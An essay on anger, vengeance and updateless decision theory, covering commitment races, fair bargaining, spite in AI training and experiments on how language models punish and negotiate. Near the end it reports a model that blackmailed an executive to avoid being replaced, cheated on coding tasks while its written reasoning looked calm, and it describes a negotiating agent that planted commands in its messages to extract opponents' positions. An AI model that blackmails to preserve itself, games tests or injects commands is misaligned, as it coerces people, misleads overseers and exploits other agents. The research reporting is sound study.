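For the herder, it matters which reading is right. If carrying out the threat is rational, he only needs to reason well, which extrapolation should help him do. If he has committed himself to doing something irrational, he needs a strong attachment to keeping faith with his past self. Schmied describes such an attachment in the story of the bomb. The person facing the boxes weeps and reaches for the glitter, but finds he can't betray himself and decides there is honour in taking the bomb. So a procedure that replaced the herder's sense of honour with a policy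 might remove what he needs to keep to the policy.

### What the policy leaves out

An updateless Jones wants Smith to expect punishment, but he doesn't hate him and would take no pleasure in Smith's time in jail. If a small fine would deter thieves as well as 60 days in jail, Jones would be content with the fine.

*Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory* argues that the victim of a wrong should look for ways to repair the harm and prevent more of it, such as making the wrongdoer pay for the damage, rather than ways to hurt the wrongdoer. It quotes Yudkowsky's view that you are making a mistake if you think about how much something will hurt someone for any purpose except avoiding that hurt. One commenter objected that repayment can't deter thefts that people rarely detect. The penalty then has to be larger than the harm, and a thief may not be able to pay it. UDT doesn't settle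 this, since a policy of hurting thieves can score highest if nothing milder works.

The policy also leaves out retaliation that the offender could not have foreseen. Suppose a traveller who has never heard of the herder crosses the valley once and takes a lamb. An angry herder would go after him. A herder following UDT would let the lamb go if such travellers never know whom they are robbing, because punishing them would deter none of them. But he can make this exception only for people who couldn't have known. If local thieves could pass for travellers, they would do so, and he would have to punish some travellers as well.

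Removing only the hatred may be harder than this suggests. Lewis thought vengefulness came in a package with love and loyalty. He doubted that a man could really love his country if he weren't at all disposed to harm its enemies, and he would not reproach an Afghan patriot for wanting to avenge his countrymen. He still condemned nuclear retaliation, because most of the people it killed would have had no say in the attack.

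If Lewis is right, a procedure might not be able to remove the herder's hatred of his brother's murderer without also weakening his love for his brother. Under UDT, that love would matter only by adding to his loss. Because the loss is so great, he would punish the murderer if there had been even a small chance that the threat of punishment would save his brother. But if no murderer could have foreseen the punishment, he would let the man go.

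## Where updateless commitment breaks down

The thieves in those examples all adapted to Jones by predicting his policy before deciding whether to steal. But if Smith had resolved to take every briefcase he wanted, whatever its owner did afterwards, a threat would gain Jones nothing, and an updateless Jones who knew this would let the briefcase go. UDT works well against people who adapt, but it gives much less guidance when each side wants the other to adapt.

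The updateless responder who holds out for 9 dollars in the ultimatum game gets them only because the proposer follows CDT and adapts to him. An updateless proposer could likewise resolve never to offer more than 1 dollar, no matter what he would reject. Either policy would win 9 dollars against someone who adapted, but if both players keep to their policies, she offers 1 dollar, he rejects it, and neither gets anything.

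Deciding sooner doesn't help, because the two players may never meet before the game and each works out what the other will conclude. Their conclusions depend on each other, so neither is logically first. According to Arbital, nobody has derived a formal solution.

### The race to commit first

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes the general difficulty as a contest in which each side gains by committing first, so both may rashly commit to incompatible demands. Kokotajlo starts with people who care only about the future consequences of their acts, and not about whether someone's past malice created their situation. They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. They will also give in to credible threats, unless doing so would invite too many more.

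Among people like this, whoever commits first can get almost anything, so each wants to commit before learning what the others have committed to. But people avoid foolish commitments by thinking for longer, so the race to commit first pushes them to commit when they know least. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees it in time. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

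Commitments that people make only to defend themselves can clash too. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but use different standards of fair division to decide what counts as bullying. Similarly, suppose the herder and his neighbour share a pasture that can feed twelve sheep. The herder has enough sheep to fill it, but his neighbour has only six. The Nash bargaining solution picks the division with the largest product of the two gains, which is six places each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each man the same fraction of the most he could use, which is eight places for the herder and four for the neighbour. If the neighbour has vowed to fight for his six and the herder for his eight, they will fight, although neither meant to take more than his fair share.

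Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that such races happen only between agents who act foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. If somebody demanded 6 dollars out of 10 and Yudkowsky thought 5 was fair, he would agree slightly less than five times in six. The other person would then get a little under 5 dollars on average, however early they had committed to the demand. Arbital has an example with the same reasoning, in which someone who refuses to take less than 9 dollars gets the 9 at most 55 per cent of the time.

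This applies the rule for rejecting low offers to high demands. It removes the reward for greed, but it loses little money only if both sides roughly agree about what is fair. In the table below, both players think they deserve the same share of 10 dollars, and the proposer takes that share and offers the rest. The responder accepts just often enough that the proposer gains nothing by offering less than he thinks is fair.

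| What each thinks they deserve | Offer | Chance of agreement | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | $4 | 67% | $4.00 | $2.67 |
| $7 | $3 | 43% | $3.00 | $1.29 |
| $8 | $2 | 25% | $2.00 | $0.50 |
| $9 | $1 | 11% | $1.00 | $0.11 |

If each thinks he or she deserves 6 dollars, they waste a third of the money on average. At 9 dollars each, they waste almost all of it.

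Kokotajlo agreed that someone who reasons as Yudkowsky does could avoid the worst outcomes, though he wouldn't call such a person a consequentialist. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, was less sure that a good solution exists. He had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009, and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general theory. Yudkowsky said he couldn't resolve the basic problem either, and that he had only been describing properties a solution would need.

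Another suggestion is to avoid seeing the other side's commitment. A blindfolded driver can't see the other driver throw his steering wheel out of the window, so throwing it out achieves nothing. Kokotajlo answered that putting on a blindfold is much like making a commitment, since the driver has decided to act on whatever he already believes. The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) defended a similar idea, that each side should settle its own commitment before simulating the other. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The post now claims only that its method might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster.

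### What to know before committing

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Soto traces commitment races to a trade-off between learning and bargaining strength. In a game of chicken, a driver who watches the other car and swerves only if it keeps coming will never crash, but anyone who knows this about him can win by driving straight. A driver who ignores the other car and always drives straight can't be bullied this way, but he will crash into anyone who does the same.

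Soto points out that if a person learned everything and then decided which facts to use, an opponent could exploit that decision just as easily, because it would itself depend on the facts. Yudkowsky objected that updateless people never need to avoid information, because they respond to whatever they learn as their earlier selves would have wanted. But what an earlier self would have wanted depends on that self's starting beliefs, or prior, and two sensible people can have different priors.

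Suppose the herder and his cousin each have enough sheep to fill the twelve places in a shared pasture. The herder grew up in a valley where people usually backed down, and he thinks nine neighbours in ten would settle for three places rather than fight. His cousin grew up among feuds and thinks only seven in ten would. Both believe that the rest would fight for half and that nobody would fight for more. A fight would leave either man with no pasture and do him as much harm as losing ten places.

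| Threat | What the herder expects | What his cousin expects |
|---|---|---|
| "Leave me nine places or I'll fight" | 7.1 places | 3.3 places |
| "Take more than six places and I'll fight" | 6 places | 6 places |

The herder should therefore threaten neighbours who want half, while his cousin should threaten only those who want more than half. Each has drawn a reasonable conclusion from the valley he grew up in. But if the herder meets a man from his own valley who reasoned the same way, both will demand nine places and fight. He could plan an exception for neighbours who look stubborn, but then timid neighbours would have a reason to look stubborn.

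He might also try to allow for being wrong about people. A reply in *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior* grants that this would help, but argues that any prior is limited and falls far short of what someone would need to know to commit to something forever.

This creates a problem for value extrapolation, although none of these writers discusses it. CEV gives the herder more knowledge, whereas UDT has him choose a policy without using all of it. To combine them, someone has to decide which knowledge he should ignore. Kokotajlo sees dangers in ignoring too little and in ignoring too much. If the herder takes it as given that a powerful raider is threatening him, the best policy may be to give in, and raiders who know this will keep coming. If he ignores too much of what he has learned, he may commit himself to something he now knows is stupid.

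### A temper shows, but a policy doesn't

Even if the herder chose the right policy, his neighbours would have to believe he would follow it. A policy doesn't show in his face the way a temper does, and someone who was bluffing could also say that he punishes thieves on principle.

The neighbours couldn't use his record to distinguish him from a man who follows CDT, because that man also punishes thieves when people are watching, to protect his reputation. The two men act differently only when there is no reputation to protect, for instance because nobody will hear about it, and then nobody sees the difference. So Smith couldn't use a long record of punishing thieves to predict what a calm Jones would do just before moving to a distant city. If Jones had a temper, Smith might be able to predict it from that.

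Computer programs can solve this problem by publishing their code. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes Tennenholtz's idea of program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that can read the other's program before it acts, and the pair is in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. In the prisoner's dilemma, a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can cooperate safely with its twin. But this cooperation is fragile, because adding a comment to the twin's code makes the original defect against it, even though the comment doesn't change how the twin behaves.

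*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents a sturdier method. Its program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cheats otherwise, so no opponent can take advantage of it. When two FairBots meet, each one's cooperation depends on a proof that the other will cooperate. Löb's theorem guarantees that this proof exists, so both cooperate. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it can prove the statement. A proof that FairBot cooperates with FairBot would make FairBot cooperate, so that statement meets the theorem's condition.

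FairBots can do this even if different people wrote them in different programming languages. Barasz and colleagues also built PrudentBot, which cooperates with itself and with FairBot but takes advantage of programs that cooperate with everybody. Real programs can't search for proofs indefinitely. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves results for programs that can only search for proofs up to a limited length, and verifies those results in Lean, a proof checker. It also reports experiments in which programs had only partial information about each other and cooperated more when they had more information.

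Language models can now predict what a strategy will do from its code, without a proof. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time. Models did worse on strategies that act partly at random, which is a problem for an owner who wants thieves to know that he prosecutes one theft in 25.

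*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) compares nine strategies written as short texts in plain English. One player could share a sum or keep it all after reading the other's text, and a language model decided what the text required. The best strategy was to share with anyone who would share back. Always sharing came second to last, and always taking came last. A generous player whose text looked selfish would have done badly, because a player gained about five times as much when someone shared with him as he lost by sharing.

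People have no source code to publish. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) says that the transparency some commitments need seems unattainable when people make the decisions in their own minds. An idealised herder could therefore lose his sheep even with a policy that would protect him perfectly if he were a computer program.

Letting agents read each other's code doesn't end commitment races either. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé describe two people whose AI assistants are arranging a meeting. One person gets 3 from meeting in slot 1 and 1 from meeting in slot 2, and the payoffs are reversed for the other. A third slot would give each of them 1. If the assistants choose different slots, both people get nothing. If each person expects the other to send a program that gives way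 to a stubborn one, both send programs that always insist on their own favourite slot, and the meeting never happens.

### What anger does better

An updateless responder can demand any amount he expects to get. Anger is less flexible, because a person has to feel wronged first. Few people could make themselves angry about being offered only 8 dollars out of 10. Kokotajlo makes a similar point about Inigo Montoya, the fictional swordsman who devotes his life to avenging his father's murder. Even Montoya couldn't have formed that commitment on a whim, without the murder. If people can make threats only when they feel wronged, there are fewer demands they can race to commit to.

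A shared sense of fairness also helps both sides settle on the same outcome. An even split is what game theorists call a focal point, an outcome people choose because they expect others to choose it too. Kokotajlo suggests that agents could learn from the ideas of fairness that cultures have developed, which let people with different interests coordinate without rewarding exploiters.

Anger can also end, often after a sincere apology, so the herder and his neighbour can stop fighting if they came to blows over a misunderstanding. Under a policy with no exceptions, the herder would have to keep fighting even after both sides had realised that the fight was a mistake. A policy could allow for apologies, but thieves might then exploit them.

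However, angry people with different ideas of fairness can reach the same outcome as the two AI systems. The herder who thinks he deserves eight places and the neighbour who thinks he deserves six will both feel robbed. Their upbringing has already committed them, so they don't need to hurry to commit before learning about each other. There might even be a slow race between families, because sons taught to take offence at less will get more from neighbours who want to avoid trouble, until they meet someone raised the same way.

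People can also clash in this way without being selfish. One strategy in Glass's tournament did not share with anyone who shared with exploiters, because that encourages exploitation. Another did not share with anyone who would take from a person who always shares. Both principles were reasonable, but the two strategies took everything they could from each other.

Kokotajlo's own experience is a small piece of evidence for keeping the commitments people already have. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, but he was later glad that he couldn't bind himself. He wrote that he has built-in commitments that served his ancestors well, and that for now he would rather keep them than try to turn himself into something else.

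### Making a clash less harmful

Some researchers now look for ways to make a clash less harmful, rather than trying to settle who should give way. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to a game that leave every player at least as well off, however they would have played the original. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) presents the idea as a way to choose between games without predicting how people will play either one.

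*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. The players first sign an agreement about what each combination of moves will mean in practice. They then write "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper and reveal them at the same time.

| What they write | Payoffs in ordinary Chicken | Payoffs under the agreement |
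|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

If both write "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance that they really crash, and otherwise both swerve. The other improvements come from having the second player concede completely, which he would never choose on his own. This gives the first player 8 and the second player nothing, and the first player then pays him part of the 8. Every payoff under the agreement is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the choice between daring and swerving is the same as before and neither player has a reason to choose differently. Since every outcome is at least as good for both, they can sign without agreeing about who would have won.

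This works only if the agreement is binding and both players choose as they would have in ordinary Chicken. They also have to pick one improvement out of many, and they may fight over that instead. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's tests on randomly generated games, payments between players made improvements possible much more often but also tended to make it harder to agree on which one to adopt.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial answer to that problem. If their programs' demands clash and both programs would accept the same better outcome, they switch to it. The assistants who insisted on different slots could then fall back on slot 3, which gives each person 1 instead of nothing. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player never expects to lose by being willing to renegotiate up to the lowest payoff he could get in any efficient outcome. Their proof assumes that players are certain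 nobody will punish them for this willingness. It also guarantees only that minimum, so people who both want the larger share may still miss out on better deals.

Surrogate goals, which Tobias Baumann proposed in 2017, redirect the threat. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend 100 dollars on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob makes his AI agent care as much about Alice burning 100 dollars of her own money as about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, but if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob is unharmed.

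Alice has to believe that the agent cares about money being burned. She may also keep threatening the business, since both threats work equally well, unless the agent is slightly less likely to give in to that threat than to the threat to burn money. Oesterheld and colleagues tested language models from around 2024 on 101 scenarios to see whether they responded to threats to burn money as they did to ordinary threats. Telling a model about the surrogate goal worked poorly. Training it on examples worked much better, and so did having the model translate the threat into an ordinary one and then respond to the translation without seeing the original. Hiding the original matters because a model may be less likely to give in when it can tell that the threat is harmless.

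A person would probably have the same difficulty and couldn't solve it the same way. If a neighbour threatened to burn the neighbour's own hay, the herder could tell himself to care as much as if it were his own flock, but he would know that he was losing nothing. The agreement about Chicken suits people better, because nobody has to change what he wants and everyone can check afterwards whether the players kept to it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that courts or damage to reputation could enforce such agreements. But the herder lives far from any court, so if a neighbour lost the lottery over the pasture and moved his sheep in anyway, the herder might need his temper to get them out.

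## Bargaining after extrapolation, for people and for AI systems

The herder needs his temper to clear the pasture only because nobody else will clear it. A powerful AI might clear it for him, or an AI agent might bargain with the neighbour on his behalf. How much he would lose by becoming gentler therefore depends on who bargains after extrapolation and whom they have to deter.

Under CEV, a single AI acts on everyone's extrapolated values and has no rival. If it returned every stolen sheep, the herder would no longer need to deter thieves. But Yudkowsky suggests that such an AI should choose a few background rules rather than manage every detail of people's lives. If those rules prevented theft but left people free to haggle, a herder who couldn't refuse a bad price would still do badly at market.

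People could also make threats before anyone switches the AI on. A group that expected to lose under the AI's rules might try to sabotage the project. Yudkowsky wants to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI's starting rules, and he tests his proposal by imagining that al-Qaeda is building the AI. The terrorists ask what they would want an atheistic American Jew to do if he were building it instead. He wouldn't follow the Qur'an if they told him to, so they tell him to extrapolate everyone's values, and he would give them the same advice. This argument only works on builders who suspect they may be wrong, and Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether even they would find something to fight over.

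Several AI systems might instead bargain for different people, as when a landlord's agent negotiates with a tenant's. Each agent then has to convince the other that it will walk away from a bad deal. If the tenant's agent acts on her extrapolated values, and those values always favor settling over fighting, a landlord's agent that knows this can ask for more.

People may also keep dealing with one another directly, as the herder and his neighbours do now. Each would still have to deter anyone who could rob him, so it matters a lot whether extrapolation changes one of them or all of them.

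### What a threat is worth

We can calculate the loss using the Nash bargaining solution, which gave the herder and his neighbour six places each in the shared pasture. Suppose A and B have 100 to divide and get nothing if talks fail. The solution maximizes the product of their gains, so each receives 50.

Now suppose A can credibly threaten to do something after failed talks that would leave him 10 worse off and her 40 worse off. If he gets 65 and she gets 35, each gains 75 compared with failed talks, and the product of their gains is 5,625. With an even split, he would gain 60 and she would gain 90, for a product of only 5,400. A therefore gets 65 without having to carry out the threat.

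If B can make the same kind of threat against A, each loses 50 when talks fail, and the division returns to 50 each.

| Who can make the threat | A's share | B's share | A's loss if talks fail | B's loss if talks fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 65 | 35 | 10 | 40 |
| Only B | 35 | 65 | 40 | 10 |
| Both | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If both are vengeful and a procedure calms only A, his share falls from 50 to 35. If it calms both, neither share falls, and they no longer lose 50 each when bargaining breaks down.

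Nash's solution assumes that the two sides always agree, but real talks sometimes fail. Suppose one negotiation in ten breaks down, regardless of who can make threats. If both sides can, each averages 40. If neither can, each averages 45. If only A can, A averages 57.5 and the other side 27.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by keeping the threat whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither had one. An AI that extrapolated everyone together could solve this by calming both at once, but an AI that looked after A alone would be right to leave his temper alone.

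It would be wrong to leave A's temper in place if both people's tempers caused the talks to fail. If two vengeful people failed to agree more than 15 per cent of the time, A would do better to calm down alone and accept 35, provided that talks then always succeeded.

A loses nothing when both sides become calm only because their threats are equally strong. If B's threat would make A lose 20 instead of 40, A gets 60 when both are vengeful and would lose 10 if both became calm. People who are unusually good at frightening others would therefore lose from a general calming, and the people they frighten would gain.

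The threats in this example also change only who gets what. In Friedman and Singh's model, by contrast, vengeful lenders made borrowers repay, and lending stopped if every lender became calm. So before removing vengefulness from everyone, an AI would have to find out whether vengefulness sustained a useful practice such as lending or only shifted money from timid people to fierce ones.

### Strong feelings inside CEV

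Even an AI with no rivals has to settle disagreements between people's wishes. In his 2004 paper, Yudkowsky wanted it to give a wish more weight if people held it "with stronger emotions or more settled philosophy", rather than only count how many people held it. He thought that a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent.

Those two groups balance only if each wish in the smaller group counts six times as much as each wish in the larger one. Suppose the 10 per cent are herders who want harsh punishment for thieves, and the 60 per cent mildly prefer leniency. If extrapolation calmed the herders until their wishes counted only three times as much, leniency would have twice the weight of harshness, even though no one had shown that the herders were wrong.

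If extrapolation weakened everyone's feelings by the same proportion, the balance of bargaining power wouldn't change. As in the division of the 100, people lose when they calm down and their opponents don't. But extrapolation seems unlikely to calm everyone equally, because some people are more attached to their anger and would keep more of it on reflection.

Calm people might not lose much even so, because settled philosophy counts as well as emotion. A herder who had concluded after long thought that thieves must be punished could carry as much weight as one who was furious with them. Anger can also be muddled, which would reduce its weight. Pretending to be angry wouldn't help, because the AI would have a model of each person's mind. But people who expected emotion to count could still work themselves up, or raise their children to be easily offended. Yudkowsky also doesn't explain how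 to compare a strong emotion with a settled conviction.

Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky moved these rules out of the initial procedure. He wrote that he had been confusing a procedure for finding out what people want with a pleasant world for them to live in, and he now thought the rules about weighing wishes belonged to the pleasant world. If the AI began with them, they might make its starting procedure too hard to change, because people who must compromise on everything must also compromise on how to end that requirement. He would put the rules back in the initial procedure only if they didn't have this effect.

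It would therefore be unfair to say that CEV rewards anger, though the AI still needs a way to weigh conflicting wishes. If it weighs them by intensity, calming a person can reduce his influence. But ignoring intensity would give the herder's desperate wish to keep his flock no more weight than a stranger's mild distaste for his methods.

### Spite in AI systems

An AI agent that bargains for someone might itself be vengeful, regardless of what its client would want on reflection. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton examine this danger in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between advanced AI systems. They call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. This covers general malice and hatred of a particular group as well as vengefulness.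 An AI that punished wrongdoers only to deter them wouldn't be spiteful. By this definition, Jones is spiteful if, in his anger, he wants Smith to suffer as an end in itself, but the updateless Jones is not.

Macé and colleagues describe several ways in which training could produce spite. One is Frank's mechanism applied to AI training. If other agents can tell that an AI will accept heavy losses to hurt them, they give in, the AI scores well, and training reinforces that willingness. An AI could also pick up spite by imitating people who retaliate even when they gain nothing from it.

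Training that rewards whoever ranks highest can encourage spite, even if nobody notices the spite. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Caspar Oesterheld imagines a tournament in which players can occasionally deduct 100 points from an opponent in secret, without affecting their own score. Players who only want points have no reason to do this, but those who want to finish first do, because the opponent may drop below them in the ranking. They would even give up a few of their own points to do it. One remedy is to split the players into two groups, have each play only against the other group, and rank players only within their own group. Nobody then gains from an opponent's loss, but each player faces only about half as many opponents, so the scores are less reliable.

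AI systems might also have good reasons to learn to punish, but learn to punish too harshly. Suppose agents in training cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. Since nobody betrays anyone, nobody carries out the punishment, and training never corrects its harshness. If one of these agents later mistook an accident for a betrayal, it might start a fight that it would never stop. Macé and colleagues suspect that something similar explains why people often take more revenge than deterrence requires.

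Spite makes conflict more likely because a spiteful agent minds a breakdown less when the other side suffers too. In the example where A and B can both make threats, each loses 50 if talks fail. Suppose that, after a failure, each counts the other's loss as a gain of half its size. Failure then feels like a loss of 25 instead of 50. If each counts the other's loss as a gain of more than twice its size, failure feels better than getting 50, so no division of the 100 can satisfy them both. They will fight even though each knows exactly what the other wants and how much they will lose by fighting.

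A little spite can be useful, however. If A carries out his threat, he loses 10 and B loses 40, so he will do it if he is willing to lose more than a quarter of a unit for each unit she loses. Making his threat credible takes far less spite than making agreement impossible, but training might not produce an amount between the two.

If the agents were powerful AI systems, such fights could destroy much of what people value. Macé and colleagues also worry that a spiteful AI might deliberately create suffering, or that spite might keep well-behaved AI systems from joining forces against a dangerous one. They focus on preferences because an AI will usually try to preserve them, so spite acquired in training could last indefinitely.

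They want AI systems that still punish to deter but have no desire for revenge, which is close to replacing the herder's temper with a policy. Developers could score agents on their own results instead of their rank, drop games in which one side can gain only if the other loses, and filter out human feedback that rewards pointless retaliation. Spite is hard to tell from deterrence because both lead to punishment. The police test for the herder suggests checking, as one approach, whether the AI still wants to punish when something else already prevents the offence.

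Removing spite could still backfire, because other agents might offer worse deals to an AI that they think has become less spiteful, just as A loses 15 if he alone calms down. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because other agents may not know what shaped the AI's preferences or may have already committed to a strategy. They also think that removing spite matters most when developers have failed to give an AI the goals they intended, and in that case a worse deal for the AI needn't be worse for people. They judge that reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm.

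Their first reason also limits how useful spite could be. If others can't tell how spiteful an AI is, its spite does little to protect it, so it loses little when the spite is removed. The decision is harder when an AI's spite is easy to see and deters others, because its developers would have to give up a real advantage or replace the spite with a policy that others believed.

### How language models punish

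Current language models punish unfairness in experiments, often more readily than people do. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 simulated participants, run on four models, with 1,159 adults. Each participant watched someone divide 30 points with another person. The participant had 10 points and could give up between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the divider's earnings to nothing. Punishing brought no material benefit, since the unfairness didn't affect the participant and nobody met again.

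People punished more when the division was more unequal and less when punishing cost more. The models mostly behaved as if any inequality deserved punishment. They punished much more often at a split of 16 to 14 than at 15 to 15, their punishment rate remained high through 20 to 10, and the cost affected their decisions less. The odds that OpenAI's o3-mini would punish were about 12 times as high as for people, and for DeepSeek-R1 about 45 times as high.

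The models also reported stronger negative emotions about unfair divisions than people did, and asking them to rate their feelings made both groups punish more. Liu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that emotion guides the models' decisions, though they don't claim that the models feel anything. A simpler explanation may be that after writing that it is outraged, a model tends to act consistently with what it wrote.

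An agent like this would make believable threats, since its own losses would hardly ever stop it from punishing. But it would be bad at limiting harm, because if it punishes a 16–14 split as surely as a 20–10 split, someone who has already decided to take 16 may as well take 20. The points were also worth nothing to the models, so their indifference to losing them is little evidence of how an agent would behave when spending a client's money.

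More reasoning can make models behave more like the selfish players of standard theory. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that models that reason before answering came closer to maximising their expected payoff. They were also sensitive to emotional instructions. One small model took gambles worth less on average than the sure payment it could have had when it was instructed to be angry, and hardly gambled when it was instructed to be afraid. Turning down an offer in the hope of a better one is also a gamble, so an agent's willingness to do that could depend on a few words in its instructions, which its opponents may never see.

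### Angry agents at the bargaining table

Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) directly tested anger in bargaining in *Deal Me Maybe*. Two copies of the same model, one as buyer and one as seller, haggled over the price of a real product. The prompts assigned each copy one of six emotional states, including a neutral one. The experiment covered 350 products and five models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

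| Buyer's emotion | Talks that ended in a deal | Talks that ended in rejection | Seller's average price cut per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.4% | 87% | 12.7% of retail price |
| Neutral | 15% | 57% | 6.3% |
| Happiness | 29% | 30% | 4.5% |

In half of the negotiations, the buyer's budget was lower than the least the seller could accept, so at most 50 per cent could end in a deal without breaking the rules. Even allowing for that, angry buyers did very badly. Sellers lowered their prices about twice as fast for them as for neutral buyers, as the theory of anger as a threat predicts, but the angry buyers walked away before they could benefit.

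In Frank's account, a threat works because it comes with an unspoken promise. That promise was missing here, because these buyers rejected almost everything whatever the seller did. The instruction for anger, to respond firmly and resist demands for discounts, also suits a seller better than a buyer, but the deal rates were much the same when the prompt named only the emotion.

Models that played angry sellers did less badly. They sold at 17.8 per cent above cost, compared with 12.8 per cent for neutral sellers, but they made only half as many sales, so they earned roughly a third less overall.

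Anger worked better in an earlier experiment with more capable models. In *EvoEmo*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 bargain over 20 items priced between 50 and 5,000 dollars. Only the buyers received emotional instructions. Buyers who stayed angry or disgusted throughout often got a lower price than buyers with no emotional instructions, though their talks were more likely to break down. As sellers, GPT-5-mini made concessions to angry and disgusted buyers, while Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly responded to any negative emotion.

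Long and colleagues then used simulated evolution to find sequences of emotions that worked well. Buyers who used these sequences saved more than permanently angry ones and almost always reached a deal. But they were tested against the same models they had evolved against, so they may have learned those models' particular weaknesses. Their success also shows that a display of anger need not reflect a disposition to retaliate. If an agent can turn its anger on and off to get a better price, opponents who learn this should stop taking the anger seriously.

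*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trade-off in a much larger tournament, though without mentioning anger. In the tournament, 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over things like the price of a chair, a lease and a job. Agents with warm instructions reached more deals but got less from each one, while agents with domineering instructions got more from each deal, partly at the expense of the total value the two sides created.

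The agent that claimed the most value put commands in its messages that made opponents reveal their bargaining positions. If an opponent then proposed worse terms than it had revealed, the agent applied gentle pressure by asking how it was supposed to accept them. People don't have to worry about being exposed this way. An agent that obeys such commands reveals the lowest price it will accept, rather than just its mood, as a person with a bad poker face does. After that, showing anger can't help it hold out for more.

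The agent with the best results across several measures planned its strategy before each negotiation and protected its plans from such tricks. It reached a deal 81 per cent of the time, claimed more value than 93 per cent of the other agents, and left its opponents unusually satisfied. Preparation gave it much of the bargaining advantage that anger is supposed to give people, though neither side in these talks could punish the other except by refusing to deal.

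### When anger goes too far inside a model

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports experiments that changed a model's internal activity rather than prompting it to act angry. Researchers at the AI company found patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions such as anger and desperation, and they could strengthen or weaken these patterns while the model worked. The researchers don't conclude that the model feels anything.

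In one test, an early version of the model played an email assistant at an invented company. It learned that the company was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without any interference, it blackmailed him 22 per cent of the time. A moderate increase in the anger pattern made blackmail more common. After a large increase, the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage over him. Schelling's point about threats applies here, because a blackmailer has power only while he keeps the secret. The released version of the model rarely behaves like this.

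The same research found that a model's internal emotions needn't show in what it writes. Strengthening the desperation pattern made the model cheat more on programming tasks, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. Hidden anger can't deter anyone, so an AI agent with such anger would have the disadvantages of a temper without its protection. Anthropic also warns that training a model not to express emotions might teach it to hide them instead of removing them. If so, an attempt to make an AI less vengeful could remove only the warning signs of its vengefulness.

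### Agents that bargain for real people

Most of these experiments used imaginary clients, and when clients were assigned emotions, the researchers chose them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is closer to an AI representing a real person. Claude models interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then bargained for them without further human involvement. In the version of the market whose deals were carried out, the models made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

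Some employees had told their agents to negotiate in a friendly way, while others told theirs to bargain hard and start with low offers. Aggressive instructions made no significant difference to how often items sold or how much buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this was because they started with higher asking prices.

The choice of model mattered more. In parallel markets, some employees had Claude Opus 4.5 as their agent and others had the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, with a median price of $12. This suggests that a client's fierceness may matter less once AI agents do the bargaining. But these were colleagues trading snowboards and ping-pong balls, and nobody could punish anyone, so we can't infer from this result how much fierceness helps when one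 side can seriously harm the other.

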